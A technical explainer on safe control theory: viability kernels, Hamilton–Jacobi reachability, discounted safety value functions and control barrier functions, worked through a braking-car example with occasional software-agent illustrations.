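Round 1 deletes the states with speed 3 and a gap of 0 or 1, because a car at speed 3 can slow only to speed 2 and so will move at least two cells. It also deletes the state with speed 2 and a gap of 0, because that car will move at least one cell. In round 2, a car at speed 3 with a gap of 2 crashes if it holds its speed. If it slows down, it reaches speed 2 with a gap of 0, a state that round 1 deleted, so round 2 deletes its current state too. Round 3 deletes nothing, so the minimum gaps for speeds 0 to 3 are 0, 0, 1 and 3. These match a direct count, since a car at speed 3 that brakes as hard as it can moves 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells before it stops. If the grid covers gaps from 0 to 5, 20 of its 24 states remain.

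The result is the kernel for two reasons. When the algorithm stops, every remaining state has an action that keeps the system in the remaining set, so the set is safe. The algorithm also never deletes a kernel state, because each one has an action that leads to a state in the kernel, and no kernel state has been deleted before it.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) trims pairs of states and actions instead. It removes every pair that leads out of the current set, then every state with no pairs left, and repeats. This gives the safe actions as well as the safe states. For example, with a gap of 3 and a speed of 2, the small car may slow down or hold its speed but may not accelerate, because that would take it to a gap of 0 at speed 3.

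Stopping the computation early is dangerous because, after i rounds, the set contains the states from which the system can avoid failure for i more steps, and failure may be unavoidable at step i + 1 from some of them. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies the theory to ecosystems, makes this distinction explicit. A safety check needs a set that approximates the kernel from below, as any safe set does however it was found, because the unfinished sets approximate the kernel from above and may include unsafe states.

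Real gaps and speeds are continuous, and a computer cannot delete infinitely many states one by one. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) therefore replaces them with a grid of states. If the constraint set is closed and bounded, the grid is finite and the algorithm stops after finitely many rounds. Under some technical assumptions, the computed set lies inside the true kernel and approaches it as the grid becomes finer.

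### How much room is left

The kernel gives only a yes or a no for each state. The safety value function also measures how much room is left. It is the smallest margin that will occur if the system does its best to stay safe:

V(x) = max over policies of the minimum over k ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(k)), where x(0) = x.

V(x) is a number. The kernel, which the previous section called V, is the set of states where this number is zero or more.

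For the car, the margin is the gap to the traffic, and the best policy is to brake fully. The gap is then smallest when the car stops, so in continuous time the value is V = p − v²/(2a), the gap minus the braking distance. At 45 m and 20 m/s, the value is 20 m. A parked car 3 m from the traffic and a car at the same distance moving at 8 m/s have the same margin, but their values are 3 m and −1 m. The value can never be larger than the margin, because it is the smallest margin over time, including the present.

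The idea also applies to quantities other than distance. Suppose the shopping assistant's user has $500 more than the monthly living costs, and the assistant has signed a contract it cannot cancel, with three payments of $200 remaining. The margin is $500, but the value is −$100 if no income arrives before the last payment.

Computing V from its definition would mean comparing every possible policy, but there is a shortcut. The smallest margin on a trajectory occurs either now or later. The margin now is ℓ(x), and no action can change it. If the system takes action u, it moves to f(x, u), and the best it can achieve from there on is V(f(x, u)). The system should choose the action that makes the smaller of these two numbers as large as possible:

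V(x) = max over u of min{ℓ(x), V(f(x, u))}.

Bellman equations, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, express the value of a state in terms of the values of its successors. With disturbances, V(f(x, u)) becomes the minimum over d of V(f(x, u, d)), and the problem becomes a game against a worst-case opponent. Hsu and colleagues trace this version to Rufus Isaacs, who worked alongside Bellman at the RAND Corporation. Isaacs distinguished games of kind, such as whether a pursuer catches an evader, from games of degree, such as how close the pursuer gets. He showed that any game of kind can be rewritten as a game of degree, so we can determine whether a state belongs to a set by computing a number.

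We solve the equation by starting with V₀ = ℓ and inserting each estimate into the right side to get the next. In the small grid, the state with a gap of 2 and a speed of 3 starts with a value of 2. The first round lowers it to 0 and the second to −1, where it stays. The elimination algorithm also deleted this state in the second round. In general, the states that survive i rounds of elimination are exactly those whose i-th estimate is zero or more.

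The zero level of V marks the edge of the kernel. If V(x) ≥ 0, some policy keeps the margin at zero or above forever, so x is in the kernel. Otherwise, even the best policy enters the failure set. The states with V(x) ≥ 5 m form the kernel for a stricter rule, under which the car must always keep at least 5 m of clearance. At 20 m/s, this smaller kernel begins at a gap of 30 m. Measuring the margin in feet would rescale V but leave its zero level unchanged, because the kernel depends only on which states count as failures.

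### The equation in continuous time

In continuous time, the model is dx/dt = f(x, u), and V must satisfy a condition at every instant. If the worst moment is now, V(x) = ℓ(x). If the worst moment is still to come, V stays constant along the best trajectory, because moving towards the worst moment does not change how bad it will be. No action can make V rise in that case. Both possibilities fit into one equation:

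min{ℓ(x) − V(x), max over u of ∇V(x) · f(x, u)} = 0.

Neither term can be negative, and at least one of them is zero. This is a Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality, and engineers call the method built on it Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. If the requirement ends at time T, V also depends on time t. The second term gains ∂V/∂t, and V equals ℓ at time T.

The car's value function satisfies the equation. The first term is v²/(2a), which is never negative. The gradient of the value function with respect to gap and speed is (1, −v/a), so the second term is the largest possible value of −v − (v/a)u. Full braking attains this maximum, which is zero. On the edge of the kernel, where V = 0, Nagumo's condition requires the second term to be nonnegative, which holds here with equality.

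The value function can have creases, where it has no gradient, for example at states from which swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Mathematicians therefore use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, which allows creases.

Derajić describes a standard solver that works backwards through time on a grid. At each small step, it estimates the gradient ∇V from neighbouring grid points and adds the step length times max over u of ∇V · f to every stored value. It then lowers any value above the margin to the margin. When the values stop changing, they approximate the solution for an unlimited future.

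### The cost of a table

A table of values needs an entry for every combination of the state variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, the car needs 100² = 10,000 entries. A system with six variables needs 100⁶ = 10¹² entries, which take up 8 terabytes at eight bytes each, and every round has to go through all of them. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables. Derajić puts it at five or six and gives computing times of seconds to minutes even for small problems.

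Six variables are too few to describe even two cars on a flat road, whose positions, headings and speeds make eight. Describing one car's position and heading relative to the other's reduces this to five, which is feasible. Derajić notes that one such table can then serve for every obstacle of the same type. But the results for several obstacles still have to be combined, because a car that must steer left to avoid one obstacle and right to avoid another is safe in each table but cannot avoid both.

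A table is also valid for only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves would need a new table after every observation.

### Approximate kernels

One way to avoid the table is to settle for a smaller set based on a known escape. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) counts a robot arm's state as viable if the arm can stop completely under maximum deceleration without hitting itself. A neural network learns to recognise such states. The set is smaller than the kernel because it leaves out states from which the arm could escape only by some other movement, but it still shows how the kernel limits the available actions. In an example with three joints, the hardware allows accelerations of up to 10 rad/s² in either direction, but the range that keeps the arm viable shrinks well before any contact as a further collision constraint becomes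 active.

*Safe and Feasible Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernabei, 2025) does something similar for cars, because computing the kernel directly is too slow for real-time control. It simplifies the vehicle model in two ways. One version chooses the steering first, then the acceleration with the steering fixed. The other uses differential flatness, a property that lets a vehicle's full state and commands be reconstructed from a few outputs and their rates of change.

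For motion along the road with accelerations of up to 6 m/s², Bernabei divides the combinations of gap and speed into four regions. In the first, no acceleration is viable. In the second, only the power of the engine and brakes limits the car. In the third, the speed limit restricts further acceleration. In the fourth, the car could accelerate harder, but it would then be unable to respect a position limit later.

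Bernabei also compared controllers with and without such bounds in simulation. The bounded controller limited the car's snap, the fourth derivative of its position, to ±0.1, so the car began to slow down earlier and more smoothly. The unbounded controller started slowing the car later and then commanded changes too abrupt for the vehicle to carry out, which could prevent a real car from stopping in time. He also tested the method on a small wheeled robot, but this test provides little evidence about how tyres behave at motorway speed.

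### Learning the value function

A neural network can store an approximate value function without a grid. Derajić trains networks offline on numerical solutions and then uses them while a robot is moving. Four of his five methods learn from grid-based solutions, so the limit on dimensions still applies to them.

His networks learn the difference ℓ(x) − V(x) rather than V itself. For the car, this difference is the braking distance. The design forces the difference to be zero or more, so the predicted value never exceeds the margin ℓ(x). A state that is already a collision therefore can't look safe, however badly the network is trained. But if a collision is unavoidable and hasn't happened yet, an error can still change the sign of the predicted value and make the state look safe.

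The fifth method, VertexCBF, uses no grid. In many robot models the rate of change depends linearly on the action, as in the car's equation dv/dt = u. The maximum in the Hamilton–Jacobi equation is then always attained at an extreme action, such as full braking or full acceleration. A computer can therefore estimate the values of many states in parallel by searching through sequences of extreme actions. With two controls there are four extreme combinations, so ten steps give about a million sequences. A network is then trained on the estimates, with a penalty for violating the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. Derajić applied this to 15 systems with up to 13 state variables, about twice what a grid allows. A table with 100 points for each of 13 variables would need 10²⁶ entries. But the search covers only a limited time, so, like an elimination stopped early, it can overrate states from which failure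 comes later. No exact solution is available for comparison at this size, so Derajić tests the learned functions by running the controlled system in simulation.

### Why learning needs a discount

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its estimates through trial and error, can also handle higher-dimensional systems, and it does not need the equations of motion. But the safety Bellman equation has more than one solution, which causes trouble here. For example, if no margin in the model is below −100, the function that equals −100 everywhere satisfies the equation, since the minimum of ℓ(x) and −100 is −100. With this solution, failure appears unavoidable from every state, including that of a parked car.

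Starting from V₀ = ℓ avoids the false solutions because the estimates then decrease to the true value function. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) states more generally that the standard algorithm recovers the kernel if its starting point overestimates the set of safe states. A neural network with random initial weights does not meet this condition.

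What is missing is a property called contraction. An update rule is a contraction if it always shrinks the largest difference between two estimates by at least a fixed factor below 1. Such a rule has only one solution and reaches it from any starting point. The safety Bellman equation does not have this property, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

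V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ max over u of min{ℓ(x), V(f(x, u))}.

If two estimates differ by at most 1 at every state, they differ by at most γ after one update. But discounting also mixes some of the present margin into each value, and that margin is never smaller than the true value. The discounted function therefore overestimates the true value, and states from which failure is unavoidable can look safe.

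The running example shows the size of the error. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s with a gap of 24 m, which is 1 m too short, and acts ten times a second. Even with full braking, it hits the traffic at 4 m/s. The true value is −1 m, but with γ = 0.99 the discounted value is about +1.1 m. The table shows where the zero level lies at 20 m/s.

| Discount factor | Smallest gap that looks safe | Updates to shrink an initial error a hundredfold |
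|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 22.9 m | about 460 |
| 0.999 | 24.8 m | about 4,600 |
| No discount | 25 m | no guarantee |

A car that relied on the first of these limits could hit the traffic at 5.8 m/s. Raising γ reduces the error but slows learning. The discounted equation approaches the original one as γ approaches 1, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) relies on this convergence. But at any γ below 1, some states from which failure is unavoidable can still look safe. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the discounted form a good but inexact approximation, and *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that the discount was inserted ad hoc.

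In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) remove this bias with a different form of discounting, which multiplies the margin at each future time s by e^(−λs), where λ is a positive constant, and then takes the worst moment as before. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so a future collision still counts as negative. They prove that the resulting update is a contraction, and in their numerical tests the zero level agreed closely with that of a grid-based solution. Their proofs are for reaching a target, but they state that the version for avoiding failure is analogous.

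For the car with the 24 m gap, a discount of 1% per step now gives −0.78 m, which has the right sign. But over an unlimited future, the method doesn't measure how much room a car inside the kernel has left. A car that stops 1 m short of the traffic keeps a margin of 1 m forever, but its discounted margin shrinks towards zero, so its value is 0. A car that stops 100 m short also has a value of 0. The function still separates safe states from doomed ones, but in a learned version even a tiny negative error can make a car with plenty of room look doomed.

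## In what senses does a safe set shrink?

Under a fixed model, the viability kernel does not change as the system moves, because it depends only on the dynamics, the available actions, the possible disturbances and the failure set. When a car drives closer to traffic, its position on a chart of gap against speed moves towards the kernel's boundary, but the boundary stays still. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) expresses the largest safe set as S(C, D), a function of the constraint set C and the disturbance set D but not of the current state.

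A "shrinking safe set" can refer to four other changes. The system may have fewer safe actions, or it may have plenty of safe actions but be able to reach fewer states safely. The kernel itself may shrink because conditions are worse than the model assumed, or the constraints may tighten over time. The distinction matters because braking early restores a car's safe actions but does not dry the road or restore a deleted file.

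### Fewer safe actions

Hsu and colleagues define a state's safe action set as the actions that keep the next state inside the kernel under every disturbance in D.

Suppose the car on a dry road chooses a new acceleration u every half second, anywhere from −8 to +3 m/s², and its brakes hold it still once it stops. At 20 m/s, one step reduces the gap from p to p − 10 − u/8 and changes the speed to 20 + u/2. The action is safe if the new gap is at least the new braking distance:

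p − 10 − u/8 ≥ (20 + u/2)²/16.

Solving for p gives the smallest gap from which u is safe:

p ≥ 35 + 1.375u + u²/64.

| Gap at 20 m/s | Safety value | Safe accelerations |
|---|---|---|
| 39.3 m or more | 14.3 m or more | all, from −8 to +3 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 m | coasting or braking |
| 29.75 m | 4.75 m | braking at 4 m/s² or harder |
| 25 m | 0 m | full braking only |
| less than 25 m | negative | none |

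At 25 m the car can avoid a collision only by braking at its full 8 m/s². If it brakes at 7 m/s² for the next half second, it will hit the traffic at 4.3 m/s even if it brakes fully after that.

The longer each action commits the car, the earlier its safe choices start to disappear. If the car can choose a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds, all accelerations are safe down to a gap of 27.8 m, although the last safe action still disappears below 25 m. In continuous time, every acceleration is safe for an instant while the car is inside the kernel, and only full braking is safe on its edge, so the choices don't narrow gradually. A software agent that submits fifty commands as a single script commits itself for longer than one that reads each result before issuing the next command, so it has to become cautious earlier.

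When a system has several controls, its safe action set has a shape as well as a size. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the fact that, if the action enters the dynamics linearly, a flat boundary separates the viable actions in each state from the rest. For a car that can brake and steer, this boundary is a straight line on a plot of braking against steering, so steering harder can sometimes make up for braking less.

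### Fewer states within reach

Let R(x) be the set of states the system can reach from x without leaving the kernel, including x itself. If the model is fixed and has no disturbances, this set never grows along a safe trajectory. To see why, suppose a safe action takes the system from x to y. Adding this step to the start of any safe trajectory from y gives a safe trajectory from x, so every state in R(y) is also in R(x).

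R(x) and R(y) are equal exactly when the system can return safely from y to x. Once back at x, it can reach everything in R(x), whereas if it cannot return, R(y) lacks at least x. The set therefore shrinks at each move that the system cannot safely undo and otherwise stays the same.

A safe set can shrink when an action can't be undone. Suppose a shopping assistant can safely spend $1,000 and its user has no further income. After a nonrefundable $250 order, the assistant can safely spend only $750 more. If the shop gives full refunds, the assistant loses no options, because it can return the goods and start again.

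Whether an action is reversible can depend on the rest of the state. Suppose failure means losing a customer's data, and an agent deletes the backup while the original is intact. The agent can undo this by copying the original again. But if it edits the original before making that copy, it can't recover the old version. Until it makes a new backup, the agent also has fewer safe actions, because an upgrade that might corrupt the original is no longer safe.

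States can also become unreachable while every action remains safe. A car parked 45 m from the traffic can accelerate to about 14 m/s and still stop in time. If it creeps forward 10 m and parks again, it can reach only about 12 m/s. Any acceleration from −8 to +3 m/s² is safe for the next half second in either position, but after moving forward, a car that cannot reverse can never again reach the higher speeds and still stop in time.

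*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr, et al., 2019) gives an example in which both kinds of loss occur together. A toy spaceship is at one of five levels, under gravity that is stronger near the ground, and level 5 is a crash. At level 4, the ship has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid it. Level 3 is viable, but the only safe action there keeps the ship at that level, so it can stay there forever but can never climb back to levels 1 and 2.

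Some systems have an explicit allowance for risk that they use up. Mballo, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and Analysis of Emergency Landing Flight Envelopes with Graded Safety Specifications*, study an aircraft that must land after its engines fail. They divide its states into nominal ones, critical ones that it must never enter, and degraded ones that it may enter for a limited time, for example to turn harder than the structure should normally bear. A cost function ℓ assigns a cost to each moment in a degraded state, and the total over the flight must stay within a budget Q:

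∫ ℓ(s, x(s)) ds ≤ Q.

If the state includes the remaining budget, that component can never increase. Two aircraft with the same position and speed may then differ in whether they can still land safely, because one has already used its budget.

With disturbances, the proof still works for the states that the system could reach under favourable conditions, but it fails for the states that the system can be sure of reaching, because favourable conditions along the way can add to them. For example, a delivery drone that has to allow for a headwind may be unable to guarantee at takeoff that it will reach a distant landing pad. If the first half of the flight is calm, the drone can then guarantee that it will get there.

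A system can lose reachable states without failing. Delivering a parcel or signing a contract closes off alternatives, and a system that refused every irreversible step would finish few tasks.

### A smaller kernel under worse assumptions

The kernel itself can shrink when actions are removed, disturbances are added, or the failure set grows. Let K be the kernel for a set of actions U and a set of disturbances D, and let K′ be the kernel after removing actions from U, adding disturbances to D, or both. By definition, some policy keeps the system in K′ using only the remaining actions and against every disturbance in the larger set. The same policy works in the original model, where it faces no additional disturbances, so K′ is a safe set there too. K contains every safe set of the original model, so it contains K′. Removing actions or adding disturbances therefore never enlarges the kernel.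 A larger failure set doesn't enlarge it either, because any set that avoids the larger failure set also avoids the smaller one.

The kernel does not always shrink, however. A car with a broken accelerator has the same kernel as before, because stopping never requires the accelerator.

Weaker braking matters much more. If rain halves the braking to 4 m/s², the edge of the kernel at 20 m/s moves from 25 m to 50 m. A car with a gap of 40 m was 15 m inside the kernel and is now 10 m outside it, although its gap and speed have not changed. Whatever it does, it will hit the traffic at 8.9 m/s or more. A one-second delay before the brakes respond adds 20 m, which puts the edge at 45 m on a dry road and 70 m on a wet one. The proof also covers delays, because a car without a delay could imitate one with a delay by waiting a second before carrying out each command. Wider assumptions about how other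 drivers may react also shrink the kernel, because they enlarge D.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* follows this shrinkage until the safe set is empty in two simple models of a running leg. At each stride the controller chooses the leg's landing angle, and an error of up to η degrees is added to it. The paper computes the states from which the controller can keep the runner from ever falling despite these errors. No such states remain once the error can exceed 10.75° for a straight, springy leg, or 20° for a leg with a springy knee.

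Mballo and colleagues prove a similar result for their budget. If one cost function is at least as high as another in every state and at every time, then from any state where the aircraft can land within the budget under the higher function, it can also do so under the lower one. For some families of cost functions, raising the cost without limit amounts to banning degraded states. But they warn that a ban can itself be unsafe, because it rules out manoeuvres that a pilot may need in order to land.

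When a system's kernel shrinks, computing the new one takes time. Herbert and colleagues simulated a quadcopter that measures the wind as it flies and estimates new bounds on the disturbances. In the framework they build on, the quadcopter keeps to a smaller region inside its old safe set, where the old assumptions still hold, while a computer calculates the new set. For a model with ten state variables, split into three independent parts, the earlier method took 3.1 hours to calculate the new set. Herbert and colleagues cut this to about two minutes by starting from the old solution and refining a coarse grid. In the full simulation, an update took almost three and a half minutes on average, which is still much longer than the 2.5 seconds the car in the running example needs to stop from 20 m/s.

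The system also has to detect when its assumptions no longer hold. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes a test on a real quadrotor whose model initially allowed for unexplained vertical accelerations of up to 2 m/s² in either direction. About 45 seconds into the flight, the experimenters switched on a fan that blew on the quadrotor from the side. When the quadrotor checked its model against its measurements, it detected a mismatch near the floor and avoided that region. Without the check, it flew into the region and hit the ground repeatedly.

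### Constraints that tighten over time

Sometimes the constraints change on a known schedule. A warehouse robot might have to keep clear of a partition that slides towards it at 1 m/s for ten seconds. Let p be the robot's distance in metres from the partition's starting point and t the time in seconds. The robot is safe at time t if p ≥ t. If it starts right next to the partition and can retreat at only 0.5 m/s, the partition will hit it, even with no inertia to slow its response.

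Nagumo's condition needs an extra term here. If the states with h(x, t) ≥ 0 are to be safe at each time t, some action must satisfy

∇h(x, t) · f(x, u) + ∂h/∂t ≥ 0 wherever h(x, t) = 0.

The first term is the change in h from the system's own motion, and the second is the change that would occur even if the system stood still. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) uses the same extra term in its safety condition for mobile robots.

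For the constraint itself, h = p − t. The robot can raise h by at most 0.5 m/s while the partition lowers it by 1 m/s, so the condition fails. The robot must end up at least 10 m from the starting point, and it can cover 0.5 m in each remaining second, so at time t it needs

p ≥ 10 − 0.5(10 − t) = 5 + 0.5t.

With h = p − 5 − 0.5t, the two terms cancel and the condition holds. The safe set begins 5 m from the partition, and its edge then moves at 0.5 m/s, the same speed at which the robot can retreat. A car that cannot reverse cannot retreat this way. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and a lorry 30 m ahead is about to roll 10 m back towards it, the car is already outside its kernel, because it needs a gap of 35 m.

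Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), in *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*, turn this into a general design rule. They start with a function b(x) that is zero or more on an ordinary safe set, and add a number λ(t) that changes with time. The permitted states at time t are those with b(x) + λ(t) ≥ 0, so the set tightens as λ falls to zero. The rule is that λ must not fall faster than the system can raise b from outside the final set. In the simplest case, the permitted rate is proportional to λ itself:

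dλ/dt ≥ −κλ.

If κ is 0.5 per second, λ may fall at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m, but at no more than 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m. The set may expand suddenly but must never contract suddenly, because that could leave the system outside it.

Some safe sets cannot be the end point of such a schedule. Wiltz and Dimarogonas give an example of a system that can stay inside a circle forever, but at certain points just outside the circle, every available action pushes the system further out. If a larger permitted region shrank to that circle, the system could not always stay inside the region as it shrank.

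A known schedule is consistent with a fixed kernel. If time is part of the state, there is one fixed kernel in the larger state space, and the safe set at each moment is a slice of it. *Geometry-Evolving Barrier Functions for Safety Evaluation in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Belardinelli and Abate, 2026) treats moving obstacles similarly, by combining the states of the robot and the obstacle. Because this doubles the number of variables, the paper approximates the value function near a single trajectory instead of computing the whole safe set. Its model assumes that the obstacle follows a known law of motion. If the obstacle's motion is unpredictable, that motion has to be treated as a disturbance, and the kernel shrinks as the range of possible motions grows.

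### Does nearness to failure mean fewer safe actions?

The four kinds of shrinkage are distinct. A system often has fewer safe actions the closer it is to failure, but not always.

Distance to failure can be a poor guide to how many safe actions remain. A car 1 m from a wall and driving away from it on an open road can safely choose any acceleration, while a car 24 m from the wall and driving towards it at 20 m/s has no safe action left.

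Even a car heading straight for the traffic can gain safe actions as it gets closer. The table shows the car braking fully from a gap of 29.75 m, again with a new choice every half second.

| Time | Gap | Speed | Safety value | Highest safe acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 29.75 m | 20 m/s | 4.75 m | −4 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 20.75 m | 16 m/s | 4.75 m | −3.0 m/s² |
| 1 s | 13.75 m | 12 m/s | 4.75 m | −1.5 m/s² |
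| 1.5 s | 8.75 m | 8 m/s | 4.75 m | +1.2 m/s² |
| 2 s | 5.75 m | 4 m/s | 4.75 m | +3 m/s² (no restriction) |

The gap shrinks by 24 m, yet the car goes from having to brake hard to being free to do anything. The safety value stays the same throughout, because full braking uses up no spare room. The car has more choices at low speed because each half second of a bad choice uses up less spare room.

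If no single action can lower the safety value by more than c, then every action is safe wherever the value is at least c. For the car at 20 m/s, c is 14.3 m. But a state with a low value can still have many safe actions. For example, a robot next to a cliff on a grid is one move from failure, but three of its four moves are safe.

The safety value can also be high when very few actions are safe. Suppose the shopping assistant's user has $1,500 beyond living costs and asks for a phone contract. Nine of the ten available contracts commit the user to paying $3,000, and the tenth is free. The safety value is $1,500 because the best choice costs nothing, but only one of the ten contracts is safe. The safe action set, unlike the value, shows how much freedom the system has to choose an action other than the best one.

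*Beyond Basins of Attraction* shows the same separation in two models of a running leg. Both legs have the same viability kernel, so a runner can recover from the same states with either one. But the leg with the springy knee has 36% more viable combinations of state and action, and it tolerates almost twice as large an error in the landing angle.

### Policies that keep their options open

The number of safe actions contains information that the kernel lacks, so Heim and colleagues use it directly. Their safety measure Λ(s) is the amount of viable action available in state s, which is a count if the actions are discrete and a length, area or volume if they are continuous. It is zero outside the kernel.

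Heim and colleagues estimate Λ from simulated trials instead of computing it from a model. Their program tries actions, observes whether they lead to failure, and fits a smooth function to the results, with an estimate of the function's uncertainty. It favors actions that are probably safe but for which the estimate is still uncertain. They tested it on a version of the spaceship with continuous heights and thrust, starting from a deliberately poor first guess. After 250 trials, the estimate was close to the true Λ, and 8% of the trials had ended in failure. On a model of a running leg, the program found most of the viable set within 500 trials, also with an 8% failure rate.

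The running experiment also shows that the link between nearness and choice holds along most of the border of the viable set. Λ falls gradually there, so the program could infer where the border was with few or no failures. Along one edge Λ drops abruptly, and the program had to fail many times to locate it. A method that learns by failing suits robots that can survive a fall, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge, but it would not suit an agent that might delete the only copy of a database.

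Counting safe actions in the current state also ignores how many will be available later. A state may have ten safe actions that all lead to a state with only one. Heim and colleagues' claim that a system which starts above some level of Λ can remain above it indefinitely therefore does not follow from the definition. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism, using an example with two routes, one of which offers an extra action that leads to a bad position. A running total of safe actions rates the two routes as equal because it counts the extra action as an advantage.

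Massiani and colleagues instead use entropy, a measure of how random a policy's choices are. For a policy that takes action a with probability π(a), it is

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a).

Entropy is zero if the policy always takes the same action and ln n if it chooses among n actions with equal probability. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, the program maximises its expected reward plus the temperature α times the entropy it will accumulate, with later steps counting for less. Engineers normally use this standard technique to make a program explore while it learns.

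Entropy is linked to viability because a safe policy never takes an unsafe action, so its entropy in a state with n safe actions is at most ln n, which is 1.39 for four actions, 1.10 for three and 0 for one. The program therefore earns a smaller bonus in states with few safe actions, and it also avoids states that tend to lead to them. Because the bonus depends on the actions the policy takes, an extra action that leads to a bad position adds little.

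In a small grid world with a cliff between the start and the goal, raising the temperature moved the policy's preferred path further from the edge and made it longer. Massiani and colleagues then trained policies without noise on two simulated machines, a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot. The pendulum had to balance without tipping past 90° but earned the most reward for leaning at 40°, an angle its motor is too weak to hold. In the tests, the experimenters added random errors to each policy's most likely action at every step. The table gives the share of test runs without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs. The pendulum's commands range from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1.

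| Temperature | Pendulum, errors up to 1 | Pendulum, errors up to 2 | Hopper, no errors | Hopper, errors up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 66% | 96% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% |

Higher temperatures made both machines much more tolerant of errors, but the benefit levelled off or reversed at the highest temperatures. The hopper's results also varied widely between training runs. The more tolerant machines did worse at their tasks. The pendulum stood closer to upright and earned less reward, while the hopper moved more slowly or, in some runs, learned to stand still.

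A program that doesn't know in advance which actions are safe faces a further risk. It has to learn this from a penalty for failure, but an entropy-regularised policy gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty makes the probability of each unsafe action as small as desired, and that the most likely action is then safe. But the penalty has to grow with the temperature. For any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature makes randomness count for more in the objective than avoiding failure, so raising the temperature can keep a policy away from the cliff at first and eventually make it fall off. Their evidence that preserving future options protects against errors is experimental, and they leave a proof to future work.

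## How do control barrier functions keep a system safe?

Nagumo's condition applies only at the edge of a safe set. A controller could obey it by driving normally up to the edge of the kernel and then braking at the full 8 m/s², but the ride would be unpleasant and any delay would carry the car over the edge. A control barrier function extends the condition to the inside of the set by limiting how fast the system may approach the edge. In many systems this limit is simple enough for a computer to enforce hundreds of times a second.

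### From barrier certificates to control barrier functions

In the 2000s, engineers wanted to prove that a system with its controller already in place could never get from its starting states to a failure. A barrier certificate proves this with a function h that is zero or more in every starting state and negative in every failure state, and that never decreases as the system moves. A system that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore cannot reach a failure, and the proof doesn't require solving the system's equations of motion. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), an overview of the field, traces the name to optimisation, where a barrier is a term added to the objective function to keep the solution out of a forbidden region.

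A certificate can verify a controller but does not help choose an action. In 2007, Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer proposed a version for systems with control inputs, which in effect requires some action that keeps h from decreasing. This is stricter than safety requires: with h = p − v²/(2a), a moving car would have to brake fully even half a kilometre from the traffic, because its spare room, h, could not decrease.

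In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada (2014) relaxed the rule. They used a function B that goes to infinity at the edge of the safe set, such as B = 1/h, and let it grow at a rate of up to γ/B, where γ is a positive constant. B can grow quickly while the system is far from the edge, but this limit shrinks toward zero as the system approaches the edge and B gets larger. For B = 1/h, the condition is equivalent to dh/dt ≥ −γh³.

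Numbers that go to infinity are awkward for a computer on board a vehicle. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, therefore also stated a condition directly in terms of h, and this has become the usual form. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state where h ≥ 0, some available action satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

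Here α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice multiplies h by a positive constant, which we also write as α. At the edge, where h = 0, the condition becomes Nagumo's. Further inside, h may fall, but the maximum rate shrinks as h approaches zero.

For a constant α, the proof of safety takes two lines. The quantity e^(αt)h(t) changes at the rate

e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh),

which is never negative while the condition holds. The quantity therefore never falls below its starting value h(0), and so

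h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

A system that starts inside the set can approach the edge but never cross it. For example, if α is 1 per second and the car starts with 15 m of spare room, it must still have at least 5.5 m after one second and 0.7 m after three.

The condition also applies outside the set, where h is negative, so −αh is positive and h has to rise. Ames and colleagues' 2019 overview presents this as a practical benefit, since a system that noise has pushed out of the set will return to it. But this works only if some action can raise h there. The car has none, because outside its kernel even full braking only keeps h constant.

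### The smallest correction

For the car, dh/dt = −(v/a)(a + u), so the condition becomes

u ≤ a(αh/v − 1).

The table shows this limit on the acceleration, in m/s², for a car travelling at 20 m/s.

| Gap | h | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | −1 | +6 | +20 |
| 40 m | 15 m | −5 | −2 | +4 |
| 30 m | 5 m | −7 | −6 | −4 |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Limits above +3 have no effect because the car cannot accelerate any harder. At h = 0, full braking is the only option left for any α.

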